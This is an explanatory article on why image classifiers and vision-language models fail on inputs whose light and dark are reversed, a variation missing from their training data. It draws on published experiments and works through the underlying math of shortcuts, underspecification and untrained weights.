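# Why neural networks fail on input variations missing from their training data

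## What is a missing training variation?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as the name of a digit. Developers collect examples labeled with the correct answers, and a training algorithm changes the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. The network often does very well on new inputs of the same sort, but badly on inputs that differ in some way the examples never did. For example, a network trained only on dark digits on a light background can fail on the same digits when light and dark are swapped. A missing training variation is a way inputs can differ when the network is used, but which the training data does not show, or shows only for some classes or sources of data.

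### Training, features and the held-out test

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is. For an input x with label y, the loss L(y, f(x)) is a number that is small when the network's output f(x) is right and large when it is wrong. Training lowers the average of this number over the n training examples:

R(f) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers would rather minimise the true risk, which is the expected loss over everything the network will meet. They rarely have all those inputs, so they minimise the average loss over a sample instead, as the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that for this to work, the sample must be large enough and come from the same distribution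 as the later inputs.

The formula for empirical risk has one term for each training example and no other terms. If the training set contains no light-on-dark digits, a network can get all such digits wrong without increasing its empirical risk.

The network computes intermediate quantities, or features, between input and output. In a digit image, these might be an edge at a certain place, a closed loop, or the overall brightness. Training favours whatever features lower the loss. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, stress that this kind of learning picks any feature that is enough to separate the classes in the given dataset, whether or not a person would see it as part of what defines the object.

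A network with enough weights can also memorise its examples, so developers split the collected data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the held-out part. Because both parts come from one source, the held-out part is "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with the training part. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a contract about the network's aggregate performance on future data from that same distribution. The contract does not cover data from other distributions.

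### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs or labels in training and in use. No method can cope with a shift that could be of any kind. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, so nothing in the pictures would reveal the change. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what they assume stays fixed.

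- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the correct answer for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook example is training on photographs of cats and dogs and then classifying cartoons of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) has a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.
- Label shift: the frequency of the classes, P(y), changes, while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
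- Concept shift: the correct answer for the same input changes, as when the word for a soft drink differs from one part of the United States to another.

Researchers use these terms differently. Tamang and colleagues, for example, apply "concept shift" mainly to the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Real shifts can also combine several types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are probably the most popular assumptions, but that critics find either one alone insufficient for common tasks.

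Missing variations are mostly a form of covariate shift. A nuisance variation is a change in the input that doesn't change the correct answer, such as a change of lighting or background. Intensity polarity, or which side of a contrast is lighter, is a nuisance variation when the task is to read digits. Replacing each pixel value x, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − x reverses the polarity, but a 3 is still a 3. In a task that asked whether a sign has white or black lettering, polarity would be the label. A network is invariant to a nuisance variation if its output stays the same when the input changes in that way.

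Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right answers do not change, because the training data gives evidence about those answers only where there are examples. A standard correction weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. This can make fifty reversed digits count ten times each, but it can't help if the training set has none, because there is no example to weight. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the weight becomes infinite wherever the training probability is zero.

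### Four cells of digits

Suppose a developer has 1,000 images, half of them 3s and half 8s, and that in use both digits appear equally often in both polarities. The two digits and two polarities make four cells.

| Training set | 3, dark on light | 3, light on dark | 8, dark on light | 8, light on dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Variation absent | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
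| Partly covered | 250 | 250 | 500 | 0 |
| Tied to the label | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

With full coverage, polarity carries no information about the digit. A rule based on polarity alone is right half the time, so the network has to learn features that separate 3 from 8 on both kinds of background. In principle, it could use one set of features for dark strokes and another for light ones and still be accurate. There is some evidence, though, that variation in the data pushes networks towards invariance. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports that the transformations to which networks grew more invariant during training were much more likely to be among the main ways in which images of a class differed.

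Full coverage does not require equal counts. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model with the same four-cell structure: two classes, one two-valued attribute, and a linear classifier. They computed the average accuracy over the four groups for a dense grid of training mixes. The balanced mix, with 25% in each group, reached 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes reached 0.918 or more. The model is idealised, but they also found comparable unbalanced mixes in experiments on images and text. The 250s in the table are best read as a convenient reference point.

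When the variation is absent, a network can learn only how to tell a dark 3 from a dark 8. The rule that polarity makes no difference fits the 1,000 images perfectly, but so does the rule that light-on-dark digits have the opposite labels. D'Amour and colleagues call such a problem underspecified because many different networks reach the same held-out accuracy, and which one training produces depends on arbitrary choices such as the random starting values of the weights. In their experiments, networks that differed only in such choices behaved quite differently on inputs outside the training distribution.

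Polarity is also an awkward variation because it has only two values. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal et al., 2021) defines "unseen data shift" as the case where some values of an attribute occur in use but never in training. The definition requires at least two other values in training, because a network trained on red and blue shapes has had a chance to learn that colour is irrelevant before it is given a green one. Removing one of the two polarities leaves no variation to learn from, so the absent case in the table is harder than unseen data shift, the category it most resembles.

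In the partly covered set, the 3s appear in both polarities, which shows that polarity is irrelevant to being a 3. The data does not establish the same for 8s, though a person would assume it. Whether networks also generalize this way is an empirical question for a later section. Because every light-on-dark image in the set is a 3, the rule "light on dark, therefore 3" is right on all 250 training images it applies to, but wrong on every reversed 8.

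In the tied set, shape and polarity both predict the label perfectly, so a network could classify every training image correctly by comparing average brightness with a threshold. Polarity is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. Geirhos and colleagues created a similar shortcut by training a simple network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. At least three rules solved the task (shape, number of white pixels, location), and nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended one. The network used location, and it failed when stars and moons appeared in each other's corners.

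Tied variations also arise by accident in data collection. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students as healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease.

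How bad a tie is depends on whether the intended feature is sufficient by itself. If every digit in the tied set is legible, the shape rule and the polarity rule have equal risk, and the problem is a lack of information. If some digits are smudged, polarity supplies the answer where shape cannot, and the network with the lowest possible risk has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. More data from the same source would only strengthen the reliance. (What to do about ties is the matter of a later section.)

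Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a way to put numbers on these differences. They consider features z that do not determine the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in use. Diversity shift covers the values of z that occur on one side only:

D_div = ½ × Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

Correlation shift covers the values that occur on both sides but go with different labels:

D_cor = ½ × Σ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

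(For continuous features, the sums over z become integrals.) Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. With polarity as the only such feature, the absent case has a diversity shift of 0.25 and no correlation shift. The tied case has no diversity shift and a correlation shift of 0.5, which would rise to 1 if the pairing of digit and polarity were reversed in use. The partly covered case also has no diversity shift, since both polarities occur in training, and has a correlation shift of about 0.28. On this measure it is a milder form of the tied case, though it looks like a milder form of the absent case. The distinction matters in practice because Ye and colleagues found that most of the special training methods they tried beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

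Real datasets seldom have cells as clean as these, but nearly empty ones are common. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the groups in a dozen widely used datasets. In Waterbirds, where the groups combine type of bird with type of background, the smallest group has 56 of 4,795 training images. In one collection of chest X-rays, the smallest has 574 of about 338,000 images. One image dataset has groups with no training examples.

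### Why an ordinary test does not show the gap

A random split keeps the gaps in the original collection. If the developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 images, any cell that is empty in the full set is also empty in the test set. In the tied case, a network that relies only on polarity scores 100% on the held-out images and 50% in use, so the held-out score cannot be used to choose between the two rules. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that validation on data from the training source is not a reliable way to select a model for other conditions without further assumptions.

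The size of the gap follows from a simple sum. Yang and colleagues treat both the training data and the data in use as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. If variation v makes up a share f(v) of the inputs, and the network's accuracy on it is a(v), then the expected accuracy is

A = Σ f(v) × a(v)

Suppose a network reads all ten digits with 99% accuracy on images of the usual polarity and 7% on reversed images. These figures are illustrative; the next section gives measured ones. If 10% of the images the network receives in use are reversed, its expected accuracy is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.898, or 89.8%. The ordinary test contains no reversed images, so accuracy on it is 99%.

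Adding a few reversed images to the test set does not help much if the developer looks only at the overall score. With 1% of the test images reversed, the score is 98.1%, and the developer could easily mistake the drop for noise. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the same point about full-sample accuracy, which is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examines whether a benchmark's overall score represents performance across its parts.

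Accuracy figures also depend on how the test images are grouped. Suppose a network trained on the partly covered set calls every light-on-dark digit a 3. If we group the test images by polarity, its accuracy on reversed images is 50%, which looks like guessing. If we group them by cell, its accuracy is 100% on reversed 3s and 0% on reversed 8s, which shows that it calls every reversed digit a 3. This is why researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, alongside the average. They can only do so for groups that someone has defined and that have test images.

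### Adversarial examples are a different problem

Neural networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause an error. An attacker typically finds them by testing changes to an image on the network itself and keeping those that push the output towards a wrong answer. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attacks that made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, but explicitly excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

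Reversing an image requires no search, because the same rule replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x for every image and every network. The change is obvious to anyone who looks, and it can happen innocently, for example when someone photographs a chalkboard instead of a sheet of paper. Robustness to tiny changes found by search need not bring robustness to reversal, or vice versa. A defence against those tiny changes covers inputs very close to the original, whereas reversal turns a black pixel fully white.

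## What happens when a network meets images with reversed intensities?

Accuracy falls, sometimes to the level of guessing, but how far it falls depends heavily on the network and the variety of its training images. In an early experiment, Hosseini and Poovendran (2017, *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*) trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on reversed ones. Accuracy fell from 99.20% to 6.68% on handwritten digits and from 95.63% to 4.39% on German traffic signs.

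### The first experiment

The digits came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, split into 50,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. MNIST digits are light on a black background, so reversing them produces dark digits on white. The signs came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training and 12,630 test photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Hosseini and Poovendran converted these photographs to greyscale, shrank them to 28 × 28 pixels, and applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's pixel values roughly evenly between black and white.

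Both tasks used the same network design. Two convolutional layers slide 3 × 3 pixel filters across the image and record how strongly each place matches each filter. The first layer has 32 filters and the second 64. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, two fully connected layers combine the remaining values, and a final layer gives a probability for each class.

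The ordinary score came from the test images, but the reversed score came from negatives of the training images. The network had already seen each of these digits and signs with its original intensities, so unfamiliar handwriting cannot explain the lower score on the negatives. The drawback is that the two scores come from different images, but this probably matters little, since such networks classify nearly all their training images correctly.

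Hosseini and Poovendran also tested adversarially trained networks, whose training set includes adversarial examples. The number ε is the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Training | Digits, ordinary | Digits, reversed | Signs, ordinary | Signs, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.20% | 6.68% | 95.63% | 4.39% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 99.34% | 6.72% | 98.08% | 7.07% |
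| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 98.30% | 3.89% | 97.39% | 8.44% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 98.77% | 6.24% | 94.55% | 11.12% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 98.74% | 16.69% | 94.80% | 13.54% |

Adversarial training barely helped. On the signs, accuracy rose steadily with ε but only reached 13.54%. On the digits, only the largest ε made a clear difference, and the network still misclassified more than four in five. Even ε = 0.5 moves a black pixel at most halfway to white.

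Hosseini and Poovendran describe the scores on reversed images as the level of random classification. This is about right for the signs, where random guessing among 43 classes gives 2.33%, or somewhat more if the guesses follow the unequal class sizes. It is less accurate for the digits. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of each digit, so answers unrelated to the image would be right about 10% of the time. The network scored 6.68% over tens of thousands of images, which is too far below 10% to be luck. Its answers still depended on the shape of the digit, but in a way that made them right less often than random guesses.

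Reversal also changes the overall brightness of the MNIST images, but barely changes that of the signs. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the reversed image is far brighter than anything in training. After histogram equalisation, a sign and its negative have about the same mix of light and dark pixels, arranged differently. Accuracy collapsed on the signs too, so unfamiliar brightness can't be the whole explanation.

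### What the second version changed

Five months later, a revised paper appeared with two more authors and a new title, *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017). The team now tested negatives of the test images, so the scores on original and negative images came from the same pictures. They replaced the original network with LeNet-5, a classic digit classifier, and small versions of VGG, a deeper design. They also added CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and asked ten people to classify the traffic signs.

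| Images | Classifier | Ordinary | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Digits, with shifted and mirrored copies in training | LeNet-5 | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG, 5 layers | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG, 9 layers | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Traffic signs, colour | VGG, 8 layers | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Traffic signs, grey | VGG, 8 layers | 98.12% | 12.29% |
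| Traffic signs, colour | Ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| Traffic signs, grey | Ten people | 98.00% | 96.41% |

The score on reversed digits is now five times higher. The switch from training images to test images is unlikely to be the cause, because negatives of familiar digits should be no harder than negatives of new ones. The change of network is a more likely cause, though nobody ran the comparison that would settle it. Both networks score 99.2% on ordinary digits, so the difference looks like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The 6.68% is best read as one small network's score, not as the rate at which neural networks in general recognise reversed digits.

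LeNet-5's errors also had a pattern. It classified too many reversed digits as 4s or 6s, which again isn't what random classification looks like.

Accuracy held up best on the photographs. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the variety within each class. CIFAR-10 contains birds of many colours, which can make a network trained on it less sensitive to colour. Traffic signs of one kind are nearly identical, and training on them in colour instead of grey made almost no difference. CIFAR-10 also partly covers the missing variation, because some birds are dark against a light sky and others are light against dark leaves. The explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary diversity alone.

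More surprisingly, adding shifted and mirrored copies of the digits to the training set reduced accuracy on digits with reversed intensities from 34.65% to 12.38%, while accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. Several repetitions gave similar results. The extra variety in position and handedness contains no information about polarity, so it might not help, but it's unclear why it reduced accuracy.

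The second version's results are less extreme than the first's, and so are its claims. The first version's abstract reported that accuracy dropped to the level of random classification. The second's describes accuracy as "significantly lower" than on regular images, and concludes only that current training methods do not teach networks to generalise concepts effectively.

### Does the failure show that networks memorise?

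Hosseini and Poovendran went further in the first version of their paper, concluding that networks trained only on raw data do not recognise the meaning of objects and possibly only "memorize the inputs". They reasoned that a network has enough capacity to memorise its whole training set, and that test images from the same source mostly lie close to some training image. A network could then score well by associating each test image with similar training images of the same class. This would fail for a reversed image, which lies far from all the training images.

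The results fit that account, but they fit a different one equally well. A short hand-coded program could tell MNIST's 3s from its 8s by marking every pixel lighter than mid-grey and counting the holes in the marked shape, since a 3 has none and an 8 has two. The program memorises no images, and it works on new handwriting. If the image is reversed, however, the program marks the background instead of the stroke. The background has one hole, where the stroke is, for both digits, so the program can no longer tell them apart.

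Failure on reversed images therefore shows that a classifier relies on polarity. It does not show whether the classifier stored examples or learned a general rule that happens to work for one polarity only. Nothing in MNIST rules out such a rule. (The next section works through how such rules arise inside a network, including a limit that symmetry imposes on networks without constant offsets.)

Two results in the second version favour the general rule over memorising. First, adding shifted and mirrored copies made the failure worse. If memorising were the cause, the copies should have helped a little, because they give the network more to memorise and make it more likely to learn a compact rule. Second, Hosseini and colleagues took some networks trained on ordinary images and trained them further on varying numbers of negatives. These networks scored better on negatives than networks trained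 from scratch on the same negatives, though the advantage shrank as the number of negatives grew. Evidently, the networks had learned something from ordinary images that was useful for reversed ones, and stored ordinary images would have been little use. This is not conclusive either, since earlier training can help by providing better starting weights.

The networks trained from scratch on negatives still had low accuracy on ordinary images. Networks therefore fail on whichever polarity was missing from training, and reversed images are not inherently harder for them.

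### Vision-language models in 2026

Each of the 2017 networks was trained on a few tens of thousands of images. Vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about a picture, are trained on vastly larger collections. These surely include some photographic negatives, X-rays and dark screens, though reversed intensities are probably still rare.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured how vision-language models cope with altered images in *VLM-RobustBench*. They applied 49 kinds of alteration, 42 of them at three strengths and seven, including colour inversion, either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The questions and answer options stayed the same throughout. The main comparison covers nine open-weight models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3).

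The test used 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers a broad range of perception and reasoning about pictures. Another 532 came from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level multiple-choice questions from 30 subjects with ten options each. Colour inversion lowered the nine models' average accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on MMBench, from about 88% to 78%, and by 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, from about 36% to 34.6%.

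The fall on MMBench is much smaller than any in the 2017 experiments, but it is large for that benchmark. The strongest darkening lowered the score by only 1.6 points. Solarising, which inverts only the pixels brighter than some threshold, lowered it by 5.6 points at its weakest setting. Saxena and colleagues describe their models as semantically strong but spatially fragile, since alterations that disturb the positions of things generally did more damage than changes of colour or tone. Inversion is an exception, because it leaves every edge in place but still did more damage than most of the other alterations at full strength.

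Inverting a colour image changes its hues as well as its polarity, so red becomes cyan. Two other alterations help separate these effects. Swapping the colour channels, which changes the hues, lowered MMBench scores by 3.2 points, and removing colour altogether lowered them by the same amount. If hue accounts for about three of the ten points lost under inversion, most of the loss comes from the reversal of light and dark, or from the combination of the two changes. This estimate is rough because the effects need not add up. Inversion can also change the correct answer. If a question asks for the colour of a car, a model that correctly names the colour in the inverted image is marked wrong, and the 10.1-point average includes any such questions.

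The loss may have been much smaller on MMMU-Pro at least partly because the models can answer many of its questions from the text alone, so changing the images has less effect. When Saxena and colleagues ran every model with the image removed, the loss of accuracy, which they call the visual gain, averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Reliance on the text is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that perception tasks depend on absolute colour relationships while reasoning does not.

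Dividing by the visual gain makes the two benchmarks easier to compare. Inversion removes about 22% of what the image contributes on MMBench (10.1 / 46.7) and about 12% on MMMU-Pro (1.4 / 11.9), so the sevenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The remaining difference may be real. Turning the image upside down removes about 22% on MMBench and 35% on MMMU-Pro, so the models use the MMMU-Pro images enough for some alterations to hurt, and inversion seems comparatively mild there. But 1.4 points is only seven or eight of the 532 questions per model, which is weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general. A better test would ask perceptual and reasoning questions about the same pictures, with the visual gain matched. The result also doesn't show how larger proprietary models behave.

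### People find some reversed images hard too

Ten people lost only one or two points on reversed traffic signs. Unlike the networks, they had pictures of the sign classes to compare against and a lifetime of seeing shapes in all sorts of colours. The task is also easy because many signs have a distinctive outline that reversal doesn't change.

Faces are different, because we recognise them partly by shading, and a negative turns shadows into highlights. *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness* (Zhao, Parde and Tong, 2025), a conference poster from Vanderbilt University, describes a test in which people and two older networks, AlexNet and VGG19, tried to identify ten celebrities from the same altered photographs. Both networks had been trained on a large set of faces. Some of the images were Mooney faces, photographs reduced to pure black and white so that few individual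 features remain visible.

| Face image | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred grey | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred grey, reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Mooney | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Mooney, reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

People and networks recognize the blurred faces with similar accuracy. Reversing the intensities lowers accuracy by 27 percentage points for people and 72 for the networks, which leaves the networks not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten names. So people are not invariant to polarity either. The comparison does not cover recent face recognition systems, and the poster's abstract does not include the number of participants.

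Practice seems to matter as well. In *The diagnostic value of grey-scale inversion technique in chest radiography*, Ledda, Silva and colleagues (2022) had three readers, one experienced radiologist and two residents, look for eight kinds of abnormality in the chest X-rays of 507 patients. Each reader saw the images in the standard display, with white bones, and in the inverted display, with black bones. CT scans taken within 24 hours served as the reference. The readers found 35.1% of abnormalities with the standard display and 35.9% with the inverted one, and they correctly ruled out about 94% of absent abnormalities with both.

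Ledda and colleagues tested whether inversion improves diagnosis and found no significant advantage. More relevant here, inversion did no harm. The low detection rates make this more convincing, because many of the abnormalities were hard to see and the readers had plenty of room to get worse. But most hospital display workstations include inversion as a standard function, so radiologists may well have seen bones displayed in black before. Their experience would then cover both polarities, unlike MNIST. The human visual system also has separate pathways for light spots and dark spots, which a later section compares with networks that have invariance built in.

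### Where polarity varies in practice

Chest X-ray software may receive images in either polarity. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence model for pneumonia from chest radiography* describes a pneumonia detector preceded by a small convolutional network that only classifies whether the incoming image is inverted. A dedicated check like this can be useful because a general detector of unusual inputs may miss a reversal. *Vmem-φ* (2026), on a detector for spiking neural networks (whose units exchange brief pulses), reports near-chance detection of flipped polarity. Brain scans also vary, since the same fluid looks dark under one scanner setting and light under another. The section on training variations discusses this case.

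In microscopy, whether cell nuclei look darker or lighter than their surroundings depends on how the laboratory prepared the sample. The common tissue stain haematoxylin makes them darker, as *Neural Stain Normalization and Unsupervised Classification of Cell Nuclei* (2018) notes, while fluorescent dyes make them glow against a black background. For a network trained to outline nuclei in one kind of image, the other kind reverses light and dark and also differs in colour and texture.

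The most familiar case is dark mode on computer screens, which turns black text on white into white text on black. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) list dark mode among the variations that every user encounters, alongside browser zoom and font size. They tested three models that locate buttons and fields on web pages and found that zooming out to 70% lowered their scores by 3 to 8 points. They did not test dark mode. *OpenApps* (2025), a simulated environment for agents that operate apps, includes a dark theme.

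Object detectors trained on ordinary photographs can fail on thermal images. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so a warm person looks bright in a thermal image but may look dark in an ordinary photograph. Labelled thermal images are scarce, so training on ordinary photographs is an appealing alternative. *Unsupervised Image-generation Enhanced Adaptation for Object Detection in Thermal Images* (Liu, Li and Li, 2020) tested this with a dataset collected for autonomous vehicles, in which each scene has both an ordinary and a thermal image. The researchers trained a standard object detector on the labelled photographs and tested it on the thermal images. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms.

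The detector scored 18.3 for people when trained on grey-scale photographs, and 52.5 when Liu and colleagues added an inverted copy of each photograph. They repeated the comparison with photographs that a second network had redrawn in the style of thermal images. People in the redrawn images still tended to be dark, and adding inverted copies raised the score from 26.1 to 49.0. A detector trained on real labelled thermal images scored 76.6.

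The inverted copies doubled the size of the training set but contained no new scenes or people, so the change of polarity is the most likely reason for the gain. Polarity was only part of the gap between grey-scale photographs and thermal images, though. For cars, adding inverted copies to the grey-scale photographs raised the score from 4.1 to 12.2, while the detector trained on real thermal images scored 81.3. A detector that fails in this way is dangerous in a vehicle because it can miss people at night, even if it works perfectly by day.

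## Why does training produce features that fail under reversal?

A network recognises shapes by comparing light and dark areas, and the simplest such comparison changes sign when light and dark swap. If the training images all have the same polarity, a network can fit them perfectly with comparisons that respond to only one sign. Its output on reversed images then depends on its random starting weights, training algorithm and design.

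### One filter and its negative

A filter with the weights (−1, +1) on two neighbouring pixels computes the right pixel minus the left. On the patch (0.2, 0.9), which is dark on the left and light on the right, its response is 0.7. Reversal turns the patch into (0.8, 0.1), and the response becomes −0.7. Most image networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The filter's final output is therefore 0.7 for the original edge and 0 for the reversed one, although the edge is in the same place and just as sharp.

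For any filter w, the response to a reversed patch is

w · (1 − x) = Σw − w · x

where Σw is the sum of the filter's weights. If the weights sum to zero, as they do here, reversal simply flips the sign.

Units usually also add a constant, called a bias, to their response. With a bias of 1, the unit outputs 1.7 for the original patch and 0.3 for the reversed one, so the ReLU no longer sets either to zero. But a uniform grey patch now gives 1.0, which lies between the two. This happens with any weights, because the average of a patch and its negative is uniform mid-grey, and a linear filter's response to an average is the average of its responses. A threshold therefore can't put an edge and its negative on one side and plain grey on the other.

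Le and Kayal (2020) prove a similar result for colour images in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They checked it by training small networks to tell diagonal edges in random colours from random noise. After 1,000 updates, a single unit was right 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9%.

In the grey example, two filters are enough. The opposite filter, (+1, −1), outputs 0 for the original patch and 0.7 for the reversed one, so the two filters' outputs add up to 0.7 for either patch. Networks trained on photographs learn such pairs. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) reports that most first-layer filters in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, have a near-opposite partner, and suggests that the pairs make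 up for the negative responses that ReLU discards. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that such a pair loses none of the response, because one filter keeps the positive part and the other keeps the negative part.

Paired filters don't make a network invariant to reversal, though. A dark digit on a light background contains edges of both signs, because each stroke has two sides. In a row of three pixels across a thin dark stroke, (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), the left side goes from light to dark and the right side from dark to light. A second-layer unit could detect the stroke by adding the light-to-dark response on the left to the dark-to-light response on the right, which gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. In the reversed row, (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), the edges have swapped signs, so the unit outputs 0.

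The first layer still detects both reversed edges, but the network lacks a second-layer unit for the opposite arrangement and higher connections that treat light and dark strokes as the same thing. Training on dark strokes doesn't reward the network for learning either one.

### What the training data leaves open

If the data neither rewards nor punishes a response to the missing polarity, something else has to settle it. Suppose every training image has mean brightness m = 0.8, and s(x) is a score that is positive for every 3 and negative for every 8. Then the score

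s(x) + a(m − 0.8)

fits the training images equally well for every value of a, because the bracket is always zero. A reversed image has m = 0.2, so its score moves by −0.6a. With a = 5, the shift is −3, which turns a 3 with a comfortable score of 2 into an 8 with a score of −1.

Real digits vary somewhat in brightness. If m ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 in training, the extra term could change a training score by at most 0.05a, so training would discourage only large values of a. Reversal would still shift the score by twelve times that maximum. Brightness is only one of many quantities that hardly vary in training, and the traffic-sign results show that it can't be the whole explanation.

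The gradient shows how a quantity like a escapes training. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss R. For a first-layer unit with weights w, the chain rule gives

∂R/∂w = (1/n) × (δ₁x₁ + … + δₙxₙ)

where δᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the unit's response before the ReLU. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training images, and so is every update. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training images (u · xᵢ = 0 for every i), no update has any component along u, and w · u keeps its starting value for ever.

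Biases fit the same scheme if we give every image an extra pixel that is always 1. In the brightness example, the dot product of u with an image is the average of the real pixels minus 0.8 times the extra pixel. This is 0 for every training image, so u is perpendicular to all of them, but it is −0.6 for a reversed image.

In MNIST, some pixels near the corners are black, with value 0, in every training image. If the first layer is fully connected, each unit has a separate weight for each of these pixels. The gradient for each weight is multiplied by the pixel's value, so it is always zero and the weight stays at its random starting value. This is harmless as long as the pixels are black. In a reversed image they are all 1, so each unit's input includes the sum of these untrained weights.

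Convolutional filters are less affected by this problem because each has only a few weights and applies them across the whole image. But it can still occur in the network's later layers. If a feature never activates during training, its outgoing weights never change, and a reversed image may be the first input to activate it.

How much these leftover weights matter depends on how large they were at the start and whether anything shrinks them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and d input pixels, trained on data that leaves ℓ directions unused. With standard starting weights, the output's slope in the unused directions is very likely to be at least

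√(kℓ / 2md)

where k is the number of units active on the given input. If half the units are active and half the directions unused, the slope is at least 0.35, however long training lasts.

Smaller starting weights reduce the slope in proportion. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also reduces it. After T steps with step size η and decay strength λ, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of the leftover remains. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 37% remains after 20,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. Melamed and colleagues studied small adversarial changes, and their theorem assumes that the training data has no component at all in the unused directions. MNIST comes fairly close, since 153 of its 784 directions hold 95% of the variance.

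Starting from a pretrained network avoids leftovers from random initialization, but fine-tuning it for a new task can distort the features it has already learned. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning, which trains every layer, with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Over ten datasets with distribution shifts, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data and linear probing 83%. On shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

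Fine-tuning can damage a pretrained feature that already works on inputs missing from the new training data. In a two-number example, the right output and the pretrained feature are both x₁ + x₂, and the new training data varies only in x₁. The model multiplies the feature by a new final weight v, which starts at zero. Linear probing trains only v and raises it to 1, which gives the right output for every input. Fine-tuning also changes the feature's dependence on x₁. With very small steps, it ends with v = 0.79 and the feature 1.27x₁ + x₂, so the output is x₁ + 0.79x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong when x₂ varies. Similarly, a network that handles both polarities after pretraining could get worse at one of them when developers fine-tune it on the other.

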